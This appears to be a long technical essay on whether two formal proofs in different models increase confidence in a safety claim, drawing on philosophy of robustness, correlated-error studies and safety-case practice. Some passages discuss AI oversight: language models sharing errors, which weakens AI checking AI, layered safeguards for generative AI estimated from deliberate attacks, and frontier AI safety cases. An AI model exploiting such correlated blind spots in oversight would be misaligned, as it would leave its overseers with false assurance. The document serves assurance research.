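Harris argued in 2021 that the common comparison of agreeing models to agreeing measurements or witnesses is misleading. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the obvious explanation is that the person on them weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. But real animals don't cause the equations that model them to imply a result. Likewise, a proof succeeds or fails because of its assumptions, whatever the real system does.

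Harris also rejects a kind of independence that Kuorikoski and colleagues had relied on in earlier work. Two models are independent in this sense if someone who already knows the result is true of the real system would not change their expectation that one model implies it after learning that the other does. The models fail this test because they share a core assumption, so learning that one implies the result is a good reason to expect that the other will too. Scales pass because anyone who knows a person's weight can already predict what a working scale will show.

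In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier takes the opposite view, that agreement among models can support a claim and that the strength of that support depends on the same factors as when experiments agree.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, also doubts agreement among witnesses and experiments. Three people in the sixteenth century might believe that the Sun goes around the Earth for different reasons. One trusts the Church, another finds Copernicus's arguments unconvincing, and the third has read Ptolemy. Their shared conclusion is false, so agreement does not guarantee truth, but it may still make truth more likely.

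Hudson's other example is more useful to a reviewer. Ten witnesses report the same licence plate number, but the driver had a trick plate that displayed a false one. Their agreement is good evidence that they read the plate correctly but not that the plate was genuine, because they would have reported the same number either way. Someone who looked up the number stamped on the car's chassis could help settle that, whereas an eleventh witness could not.

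Hudson recommends using different methods to establish different properties of the same thing. For example, a sweet taste, white flesh and a crunchy texture together suggest an apple. A reviewer can similarly check a model without a second proof by deriving another prediction from it and measuring the result. The dry-floor model of the warehouse robot predicts that it stops in 1.5 seconds, with a half-second delay and one second of braking. If the measured time is 2.5 seconds and the delay is indeed half a second, the brakes are only half as strong as assumed.

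### A test by rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) gives up on independence and asks what each new result rules out. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Pollen from other plants moved too, which ruled out the grains' unusual shape as the cause. Powdered rock also moved, which ruled out a force found only in living matter. Later experiments changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and eventually the best remaining explanation was that moving molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

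Most of these experiments were very similar, and a failure in one would have cast doubt on the others. They were still valuable because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

Schupbach sets five conditions for a new result to add support. Applied to proofs, they are:

1. Someone has already proved the claim in one model.
2. The preferred explanation accounts for that success, and so does a rival explanation, such as "the proof worked only because it assumed perfect sensors".
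3. The two explanations compete, so that accepting one leaves no reason to accept the other.
4. If the preferred explanation is right, a proof in the second model should succeed. If the rival is right, it should fail.
5. The second proof succeeds.

The fourth condition matters most to a reviewer. Before anyone attempts the second proof, someone should name an explanation of the first result under which the attempt would fail. If nobody can, a successful second proof adds nothing. Otherwise, its value depends on how serious a concern that explanation was.

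Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this test cannot work for models with incompatible assumptions, which would exclude the rival models in a cross-check. To support a claim about the real system, the preferred explanation must be that the claim is true and that both models are adequate, and not just by luck. If the reviewer thinks the difference between the models matters, at most one of them can be adequate, so the preferred explanation is impossible. If the reviewer thinks the difference is irrelevant, both proofs were bound to give the same answer, and no rival explanation predicts a failure.

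Harris illustrates the two cases with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, so if two people name the same suspect, their agreement cannot come from both having seen it. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so answers after the first add no evidence.

A reviewer usually doesn't know whether an assumption matters. Harris treats this as being unsure which room one is in, and concludes that the test fails in this case too. That inference seems doubtful, because the test appears to require only that the reviewer give some probability to both explanations and that the two make opposite predictions about the second proof. Both conditions hold for an unsure reviewer.

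Harris also points out that agreement in Room A can be informative even without an explanation. If exactly one person is a witness and everyone names the same suspect, then the witness named that suspect, whoever the witness is. Likewise, if two proofs of a claim are correct and either model is adequate, the claim is true of the real system, and nobody has to know which model is the adequate one. But both models may be inadequate. Adding models helps only if they cover the possibilities that matter.

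A more recent objection is that a theorem is a logical truth, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and could learn nothing from its proof. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen attributes this objection to McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) and replies that real people are not perfect reasoners. Under the two rules Lehtinen proposes for them, confidence that a result depends on an assumption should rise when a new derivation uses the assumption and fall when a derivation succeeds without it.

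The second rule stops irrelevant assumptions from gaining credit. If someone adds "the moon is made of green cheese" to the assumptions of a valid proof, the proof stays valid, so without the rule the added assumption would gain credit from every such proof. Under the rule it gains none, because the shorter proof reaches the same result without it.

### Three pairs of proofs

Suppose two teams prove that the ACAS Xu networks keep fast aircraft apart. The first follows Bak and Tran, running the actual networks on rounded positions and checking for collisions once a second. The second follows Teuber and colleagues, treating the networks as functions on real numbers and covering every instant. The first team might succeed because it misses collisions that happen between checks, in which case the second proof should fail. The second team might succeed because its proof ignores computer arithmetic,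 which changes some of the networks' advice. If such a change caused collisions at the checked moments, the first proof should fail.

The two proofs make a strong pair because each rules out a plausible explanation for the other's result. Both would still miss a collision that happens between checks and only because of computer arithmetic. If both teams also assume perfect sensors, neither proof covers a wrong reading.

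The warehouse robot's rule is that it brakes more than 3 metres from the wall, and two proofs of its safety can form a weak pair. One proof assumes a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 2 metres. The other assumes 1.9, for slightly worn brakes, which gives about 2.05 metres. The second proof shows that the rule doesn't depend on brand-new brakes, but nobody would have thought it did with a metre to spare. Neither proof covers the serious danger, a floor so slippery that the deceleration falls to 0.5 and the robot needs 5 metres to stop. As Lehtinen notes, varying only what everyone already expects to be irrelevant barely changes confidence.

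If the second team just converts the robot's safety proof from metres to feet, the new proof doesn't test the original assumptions, because any assumption that is false in one version is also false in the other. The conversion might reveal an arithmetic mistake, but a proof checker is better at finding those.

A change of notation can be harder to recognise than a change of units. In the off-switch game, one proof might show that deferring gives the robot the highest expected value. Another might show that it gives the lowest expected regret, where regret is how far the robot's result falls short of the best it could have achieved for that value of *U*. With a perfectly rational human, deferring always achieves the best possible result, so its regret is zero. Minimising expected regret here is the same calculation as maximising expected value, even though it sounds like a different theory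 of decision-making, and both proofs assume a human who never makes a mistake. Two proofs count as one if a routine translation turns one into the other.

### Equivalent definitions can share an error

In the 1930s, logicians tried to define which functions a person could compute by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations, and Alan Turing used an imaginary machine. All three definitions cover the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are exactly the functions a person could compute by following fixed rules, and textbooks often cite the agreement between the definitions as evidence for it.

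In the 1960s the logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error when several definitions are equivalent. The definitions might all leave out the same thing, and a proof of their equivalence would not reveal it.

Two definitions can be equivalent and still both fail to cover everything computable. For example, the primitive recursive functions can be defined using a restricted kind of equation, or using programs in which every loop's number of repetitions is fixed before it starts. These definitions are provably equivalent, but both leave out the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast but could be computed by a person following fixed rules with enough time and paper.

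Turing also considered what a human clerk does when calculating, such as reading a limited number of symbols at a time and following a finite list of rules, and argued that his machine can do all of it. His argument compares the definition with the thing it is supposed to define, so it seems better evidence for the thesis than another equivalent definition would be.

Two definitions of "safe" raise the same problem. If a team proves they are equivalent, it can use whichever is more convenient, but someone still has to compare one of them with what people want.

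### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Having separate authors may not make two proofs independent. Engineers have long hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes, so that a majority vote among their programs would almost always be right. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

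In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

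Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, or just under 1 percent. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

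Some programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles when the task required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons always agree in real numbers, but they sometimes differ with a computer's limited precision. The programmers had not copied each other. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

The experiment used students and a single problem, so the factor of ten does not apply to other projects. Most failures still affected only one program, so the result does not show that a second program is useless. But people who write formal definitions face the same difficulty. If a requirement is easy to misread, two authors who never meet may misread it in the same way.

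### When one AI system writes both formalizations

The programmers in that experiment were different people, whereas an AI system asked to formalize a claim twice has the same training both times and may resolve an ambiguous sentence the same way. A proof checker will catch invalid steps whoever wrote them, but it will not detect an attacker that both formalizations leave out.

Using a second AI system from another company adds less independence than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent if each question has four options and errors are random. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs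 differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues likewise found that language models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

These studies are a good reason not to assume independence. But they measured answers to test questions and similar tasks, not formalizations of safety claims, so we can't infer from them how often two AI-written specifications share an error.

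AI also makes extra proofs easy to produce. A developer who can generate fifty formalizations overnight can report fifty agreements, but that number will be very weak evidence for the safety claim. It would be more useful for a person to choose which assumption to replace, and to hide the first formalization from the system that writes the second. Another AI system could then look for cases that satisfy both specifications but that people would call unsafe.

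A team can also test the cross-check by planting errors, such as removing a known requirement from the first specification or adding a false assumption to the first model, and counting how many the second formalization exposes. If it exposes only two of twenty, its agreement on the real claim is weak evidence for that claim. A high score is less conclusive than a low one, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

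### What two proofs commonly share

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because many climate models are variants of others. Lloyd concludes that the models are often not independent enough to be treated like separate measurements, and puts more weight on direct evidence for the assumptions inside each model. A reviewer of two proofs can do the same. Wherever the proofs share an item in the table below, the team should either change it in one of them or test it against the real system.

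| Shared element | What to ask | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Did each team write its own from the original requirement? | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to discard duplicate requests |
| Authors | Did anyone involved want the second proof to fail, and are the failed attempts on record? | Programmers working apart confused angles with their cosines |
| Tools | Do both proofs depend on the same prover, library or script? | A script reported IronFleet's crashed prover as a success |
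| Threat model (the list of what an attacker can do) | Which known attacks does each model permit? | Both proofs of TLS 1.3 overlooked a machine that talks to itself |
| Omitted parts of the world | What does the real system depend on that neither model mentions? | The proof of Verdi did not account for memory |

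## Calculating how much a second proof should raise confidence

Two agreeing proofs usually justify more confidence than one. We can roughly estimate how much more using elementary probability, starting from the chance that a safety argument is flawed.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound, and write P(*X* | *A*) for the probability of *X* given *A*. Then

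P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their accuracy. Ord and colleagues point out that even someone who gives their method only a 10 percent chance of being right should raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

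A formal proof rules out a violation in the model, so P(*X* | *A*) is zero and all the risk comes from the second term. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model does not fit the system, and a 30 percent chance of a violation in that case, the risk is 3 percent. Usually nobody can justify a figure like the 30 percent, so the cautious choice is to use 100 percent, which makes the risk 10 percent.

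### The limit on a single proof

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It can support the same claim with several separate lines of argument, called argument legs. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculate how much confidence these legs add. They treat confidence as a degree of belief, so 90 percent confidence in a claim leaves 10 percent doubt.

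If a leg consists of a proof, the claim is certain as long as the proof's assumptions hold. In the worst case it is false whenever they fail, so

doubt about the claim ≤ P(the assumptions fail)

If a proof's assumptions have a 10 percent chance of failing, the proof alone can justify at most 90 percent confidence in its conclusion. Making the proof longer or more elegant does not change this, but other evidence might justify more confidence.

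Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts: an adequate background theory, an adequate model derived from it, and a correct calculation. Suppose these have probabilities of 99, 90 and 98 percent, each given that the parts before it are in order. The argument is then sound with probability 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 87 percent. A machine-checked proof could raise the last figure to nearly 100 percent, but the product would rise only to about 89 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is then about the model, so a second proof in a different model is more useful than another check of the first proof.

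According to Ord and colleagues, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The explosion released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

### Two proofs of the same claim

With two proofs, the claim can be false only if both sets of assumptions fail. This gives Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound:

doubt about the claim ≤ P(both sets of assumptions fail)

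Suppose each proof's set of assumptions has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sets fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the proofs share some assumptions, so that the second set has a 50 percent chance of failing when the first does, the chance is 5 percent. If they share every doubtful assumption, the chance stays at 10 percent and the second proof adds no confidence.

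Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely. Discovering that one set of assumptions is false shows that the team does not understand the system very well, which is a reason to trust the other set less. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together ten times as often as independence predicts. If proofs did the same, the 1 percent would become 10 percent, and the second proof would add no confidence.

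Dependence between the proofs' assumptions can also raise confidence. If one proof assumes that a sensor reports at least ten times a second and the other assumes that it reports less often, one of the assumptions must hold, so the claim is certain if nothing else is in doubt. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that a team might choose a second argument to cover the weaknesses of the first, but they expect weaker assumptions to require more evidence.

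Ord and colleagues describe the 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. The analysis first argued from several theories that any such black hole would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, it argued that a stable black hole would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. In case that was wrong too, it showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers the case where the previous one fails, so together the three are much stronger than three versions of the first.

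### A proof and a statistical test

The second line of evidence can be a test instead of a proof. If a system handles 4,603 randomly chosen demands without failing, statisticians can claim with 99 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. This assumes that the tests represent real use and that the demands are independent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood work through an example with a weaker test, which would give 90 percent confidence if its assumptions held. Those assumptions have a 10 percent chance of failing, so the doubt is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, and the test alone supports 81 percent confidence. A proof whose assumptions are just as likely to fail supports 90 percent. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the claim depends on the test only in the 10 percent of cases where the proof's assumptions fail. The combined doubt is then 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019,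 which leaves 98.1 percent confidence.

The same formula covers dependent assumptions:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions fail | Confidence from two proofs | Confidence from a proof and the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99% | 98.1% |
| 5% (partly shared) | 95% | 94.5% |
| 10% (wholly shared) | 90% | 90% |

On its own, the test is much weaker than the second proof, but it adds almost as much confidence. A proof and an independent test give more confidence than two proofs that share half their doubt. A team that can run only one more check should therefore care less about how strong the check is than about how much doubt it shares with the first proof.

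### Models that are all literally false

Taken literally, the assumptions of almost every model are certain to fail. No floor slows a robot at exactly 2 metres per second squared, and no aircraft flies in a perfectly straight line. The probability that both rival models' assumptions fail is then 100 percent, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Ord and colleagues avoid this by asking whether a model is adequate, that is, whether it predicts the relevant features of the system as precisely as the question requires. Newtonian mechanics is false but adequate for many purposes, though not for the orbits of electrons. In the bound, "the assumptions fail" therefore has to mean "the model is not adequate for this claim", and the assumption doubt is the probability of that. Two models that contradict each other can both be adequate, just as a flat map and a globe can both give the right distance across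 a town.

Adequacy has to mean more than "gives the right verdict on the claim". If that were all it meant, two models that agree would always be both right or both wrong. Doubt about the assumptions would then be the same as doubt about the claim, and the calculation would be circular.

A reviewer needs a standard for the model that does not mention the verdict. For the warehouse robot, the standard could be predicting the stopping distance to within half a metre. The dry-floor model predicts 2 metres, so if it meets this standard, the robot stops within 2.5 metres and braking more than 3 metres from the wall is safe. People can check whether the model meets the standard by measuring stopping distances, whether or not anyone has proved the rule. If the robot needs 2.7 metres, the model fails the standard but the robot still stops in time, which is one reason the bound gives only an upper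 limit on doubt.

### When a successful check lowers confidence

A successful proof can change how likely its own assumptions are to hold. Suppose a reviewer has 10 percent assumption doubt and thinks the claim has an even chance of being provable if the model is adequate. If the model is inadequate because the specification is far too weak, a proof is certain to succeed. Out of 100 such cases, the 10 with an inadequate model all yield a proof, and the other 90 yield 45 proofs. Since 10 of the 55 proofs come from an inadequate model, the assumption doubt after a successful proof is about 18 percent, and the bound has to use this updated figure.

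Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied such effects with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain quantities by probabilities. Theirs has six variables:

- the system's true failure rate
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the system passes formal verification against the specification
- whether the oracle, which judges each test result, is correct
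- whether the tests find any failures
- whether an assessor accepts the claim, which is that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands

Errors in the specification and the oracle can go together, which makes the verification leg and the testing leg dependent.

In one plausible example, verification alone leaves 12 percent doubt, 4,602 tests without a failure also leave 12 percent, and the two together leave 4.5 percent, so the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt. But the example starts from favourable beliefs: a 35 percent chance that the specification is wrong, a 50 percent chance that the oracle is wrong, and only a 10 percent chance that both are. If the errors were independent, the chance of both would be 17.5 percent, and Littlewood and Wright's formula would give a combined doubt of about 7 percent. If the chance of both were 25 percent, the combined doubt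 would be about 9 percent.

They also found a case in which good news from verification makes matters worse. It involves 10,006 tests without a failure:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.01% | 0.03% |
| Verification only | 96.59% | 3.9% |
| Tests only | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.71% | 3.7% |

Verification raises confidence when it is the only evidence, but after the tests it lowers confidence from 99.96 to 96.71 percent. Confidence falls because the assessor initially thinks that a system built to a correct specification has only about a 1 percent chance of being perfect. Almost no imperfect system passes verification against a correct specification, but Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every system passes against a wrong one. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong,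 so it makes the assessor much more suspicious of the specification.

In this example, a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle, which would have missed any failures during testing, so the pass also casts doubt on the tests. It nearly rules out a good but imperfect system with a correct specification, which had been the most likely explanation of the test results.

Littlewood and Wright found this case by a numerical search and concede that some of its starting beliefs look unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. They do not claim that such cases are common. The effect also depends on the claim, because a result lowers confidence in a claim only if that result was less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A system that never fails is certain to pass a test for failures, so they can prove that, in their model, failure-free testing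 never lowers confidence that a system is perfect.

Before attempting a proof, experts should estimate how likely it is to succeed in an adequate model. If they expected it to fail and it succeeds, they should inspect the specification and the tools before trusting the result. IronFleet's faulty script, for example, would have reported success for any program.

### Formulas for different kinds of dependence

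Littlewood and Wright's network needs 12 numerical inputs for a simplified example. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose something simpler for Assurance 2.0, their method of building safety cases. The assessor decides how the parts of an argument are related and picks a formula to match. For two parts with 95 and 90 percent confidence, the main options are:

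| How the parts are related | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they may overlap completely | The larger of the two | 95% |
| Each covers a separate half of the concerns | The average | 92.5% |
| The claim needs both, and they are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 | 85.5% |
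| The claim needs both, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10) | 85% |

The same two numbers can justify confidence anywhere from 85 to 99.5 percent. Someone who reports "two proofs" has to specify whether each proves the whole claim. In Teuber and colleagues' work on collision avoidance, one proof shows that a set of rules is safe, and another shows that the network obeys them. The claim needs both, so the second proof completes the argument rather than cross-checking it.

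Confidence in a claim falls quickly when the claim depends on several parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) considers the claim that a developer takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case and then remove the system, each within a time limit. If confidence in the three steps is 48, 81 and 56 percent, each given that the earlier ones succeed, overall confidence is about 22 percent.

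Dependence between two proofs matters most when each provides only weak support. Two proofs that each give 49 percent confidence give 74 percent together if they are independent. Without independence, the combined figure could be anywhere from 49 to 98 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the chosen relationship is the right one. If an assessor is 90 percent sure that the two legs in the first row are diverse and independent, their method lowers 99.5 percent to about 89.5 percent. This seems too low, because the stronger leg alone supports 95 percent. If only independence is in doubt, one could use 95 percent for the case where it fails, which gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent.

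Confidence is calculated only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound and dealt with the objections to it. This order prevents a high average from hiding one part that is probably false. A team with a known counterexample also has to resolve it first and cannot just subtract a few percentage points from its confidence.

### A floor that more proofs cannot lower

If two proofs can fail for the same reason, so can ten. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for safeguards around generative AI, gives a formula for several detectors that are all meant to catch the same dangerous event. Let *γ* be the probability of a common cause that could defeat all of them at once. If it is absent, the detectors fail independently with probabilities *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and so on. Then

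P(all fail) ≤ *γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *ε*₁ × *ε*₂ × … × *ε*ₙ

The formula applies equally to the assumptions behind several proofs. Suppose each proof has a 10 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own, and there is a 2 percent chance that they all share a fatal omission:

| Number of proofs | Limit on doubt with no common cause | Limit on doubt with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
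| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

The second proof raises confidence a lot, the third a little, and the rest hardly at all. Eslamimehr concludes more generally that nobody can certify a failure probability below *γ* by adding layers or improving them individually. Getting below *γ* requires reducing the common cause. If every proof omits the computer's memory limit, for example, measuring memory use once would raise confidence more than fifty further proofs that omit it too.

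For two checks, Eslamimehr also gives an exact formula that uses the correlation *ρ* between their failures. If each fails with probability 10 percent, both fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of 0.44, which many people would regard as moderate, raises the probability that both fail to about 5 percent, from 1 percent with no correlation.

### When the second model disagrees

Suppose one team proves in a continuous model that a collision-avoidance network keeps two aircraft apart. A second team uses a model that rounds the aircraft's positions, as Bak and Tran did, and finds a collision. Before either team started, a reviewer estimated a 10 percent chance that the continuous model was inadequate, a 20 percent chance that the rounded model was, and a 5 percent chance that both were. If both teams had found proofs, the doubt about the safety claim would have been at most 5 percent,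 assuming that their success did not change these estimates.

Adequate models cannot give opposite verdicts, so the disagreement eliminates the case in which both are adequate. The other three cases had a total probability of 25 percent, and dividing each by 25 percent gives its new probability:

| Which model is adequate | Before | After the disagreement | Is the safety claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
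| Both | 75% | 0% | |
| Only the continuous one | 15% | 60% | Yes |
| Only the rounded one | 5% | 20% | No |
| Neither | 5% | 20% | Unknown |

The chance that the claim is false is now between 20 and 40 percent, up from at most 10 percent with the continuous proof alone. This assumes that the disagreement was equally likely in all three remaining cases. If the disagreement is three times as likely when the rounded model is inadequate, because coarse rounding tends to create false alarms, the range becomes roughly 8 to 31 percent.

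The reviewer should not rely on these numbers alone, because the team can replay the flight without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, and the replay represents real flight well enough, the claim is false.

If the collision disappears, the rounded model is inadequate and two cases remain, with original probabilities of 15 and 5 percent. The doubt is then at most 5/20, or 25 percent. This is more than the original 10 percent, even though nobody has found a flaw in the continuous proof. The increase comes from the reviewer's belief that the models tend to fail together. If their failures were independent, the doubt would return to 10 percent.

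Whether the increase is reasonable depends on why the collision disappeared. A coarse grid affects only the rounded model, so it is no reason to distrust the continuous one. If the replay showed that both teams had misunderstood how the aircraft turn, the higher figure would be justified or even too low. Estimating the chance of each cause of failure separately is therefore better than guessing one number for the overlap.

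Test results can also contradict a proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that if the proof implies that a certain kind of failure never occurs, a single such failure in testing reduces confidence in the proof to zero. The test results may still support a much weaker claim by themselves. For example, one failure and 6,635 successes support 99 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands.

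### Where the numbers can come from

Published error rates give a starting point for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues collect several:

| Source of errors | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retracted biomedical papers, as recorded | 0.006% |
| Retracted biomedical papers, if all journals received the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses in hospitals | About 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |

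None of these rates measures errors in formal proofs. Dose and rounding errors are calculation mistakes, which machine checking largely removes. Retraction rates include only flaws that somebody noticed and considered serious, so Ord and colleagues treat them as a lower limit.

Their closest comparison is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which relied on an estimate that the machine had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument, which had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The estimate took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance that the argument was wrong would have been 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk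 it reported.

Measurements are better than rates from other fields for judging whether a particular model is adequate. If the dry-floor model has predicted the robot's stopping distance to within half a metre in 1,000 varied trials, its assumption doubt should be low for similar floors. The trials provide little evidence about kinds of floor that nobody tested.

The overlap between two proofs is the hardest input to estimate, and planted errors are probably the best source of evidence. If the second formalization exposes 15 of 20 errors planted in the first, it misses a quarter of them. With 10 percent doubt about the first proof's assumptions, that suggests a joint doubt of about 2.5 percent. If it exposes only 2 of the 20, the joint doubt is about 9 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because natural errors may be harder to expose. Eslamimehr similarly recommends estimating *γ*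 from exercises in which people deliberately attack the safeguards.

Expert judgement has to supply the rest, and it deserves some suspicion even in mature sciences. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. It found that physicists were repeatedly overconfident about their accuracy, even though colleagues and rivals around the world checked their work.

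Many practitioners are reluctant to use such numbers. Barrett and colleagues describe interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom had a positive opinion of quantitative methods. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports that earlier research identified the extra effort these methods require as a barrier, and offers a way to estimate that effort before committing to a method.

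The numbers are more useful for comparing options than for describing how safe a system is. In the earlier example with 10 percent doubt in each proof, a reviewer who cannot justify a single value for the overlap can still report that confidence lies between 90 and 99 percent. Investigating the shared assumptions could therefore raise confidence by up to nine percentage points, while a third proof with the same assumptions would leave the range unchanged.

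## Recording the cross-check in a safety case

The people who decide whether to use a system need to know what each proof assumed and what happened when someone replaced an assumption. A safety case is the natural place to record this. Nuclear and defence engineers have for decades written safety cases with argument legs, which are separate lines of argument for the same claim, and AI developers have begun to do the same.

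### Argument legs in nuclear power and defence

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems to protect its reactor. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the plan was for a computer-based primary system that protects against all faults and a non-computerized secondary system that covers the more likely ones.

The safety case had to show how rarely the primary system's software would fail when needed. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe an argument with two legs, one that relied on indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and one that relied on direct evaluation of the finished system. Evaluating software can include tests and static analysis, which examines a program without running it. A careful design process reduces faults throughout the program, including in untested parts, and the evaluation can catch faults that remain.

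The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) set requirements for safety-related software in military equipment. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe its legs, or lines of argument, as a logical proof and a probabilistic claim based on statistical analysis. The proof relies on the assumption that the formal specification captures what the engineers wanted. Testers can judge results against the engineers' own requirements, so a long run without failures also supports that assumption. The proof helps when nobody can run enough tests to support a very low failure rate. The standard became obsolete in April 2005, but *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that people kept downloading it and that the ministry, lacking a good replacement, decided to bring it back.

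The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expects two legs, which its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) calls "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". People independent of the supplier carry out the second leg on the finished product, using different methods from the supplier's where practicable. For the UK EPR reactor design, this leg consisted of statistical testing, static analysis and compiler validation. Strengthening one leg can reduce what ONR requires of the other, but both must be sound. However strong the legs are, ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the lowest failure rate that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system.

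The guide also covers what to do when one leg undermines the other. If the independent checks find many faults, the operator has to re-examine the production process for similar errors, as well as correcting the faults, and then repeat enough of the checks on the corrected system. The same rule would suit a pair of proofs. If the second proof exposes a false assumption in the first model, the team should look for similar mistakes elsewhere in that model before repairing it and trying both proofs again.

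### How AI safety cases treat formal proofs

A proof is usually one piece of evidence in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, keep the mathematics outside the case. The case contains a simple claim, such as "this source code satisfies this specification", and cites the proof in support. Separate claims explain why the methods and tools deserve trust. Examining these separate claims might have exposed IronFleet's faulty script.

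Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, which also include experiments, expert judgement and field data. They also explain why the traditional deductive safety case fits AI poorly. Engineers specify what an aircraft control system should do and then show that it does so, whereas developers discover many of a large neural network's abilities after training. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so developers compare the system with whatever people used before. An outside supplier may also update the network without notice, after which the proof no longer describes the system in use.

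In most detailed sketches of AI safety cases, the argument is that a system lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards would contain it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases from government, non-profit and company teams, and notes that none of it has been formally peer reviewed.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues examined an argument that an AI system cannot give cyberattackers dangerous help. Following Assurance 2.0, they assessed the argument's logic, estimated confidence in its lowest-level claims, and combined the estimates. They made the estimates with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's reasons, and revise their answers. They used language models in place of all the experts, which makes the procedure easier for outsiders to repeat and inspect. But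 language models tend to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

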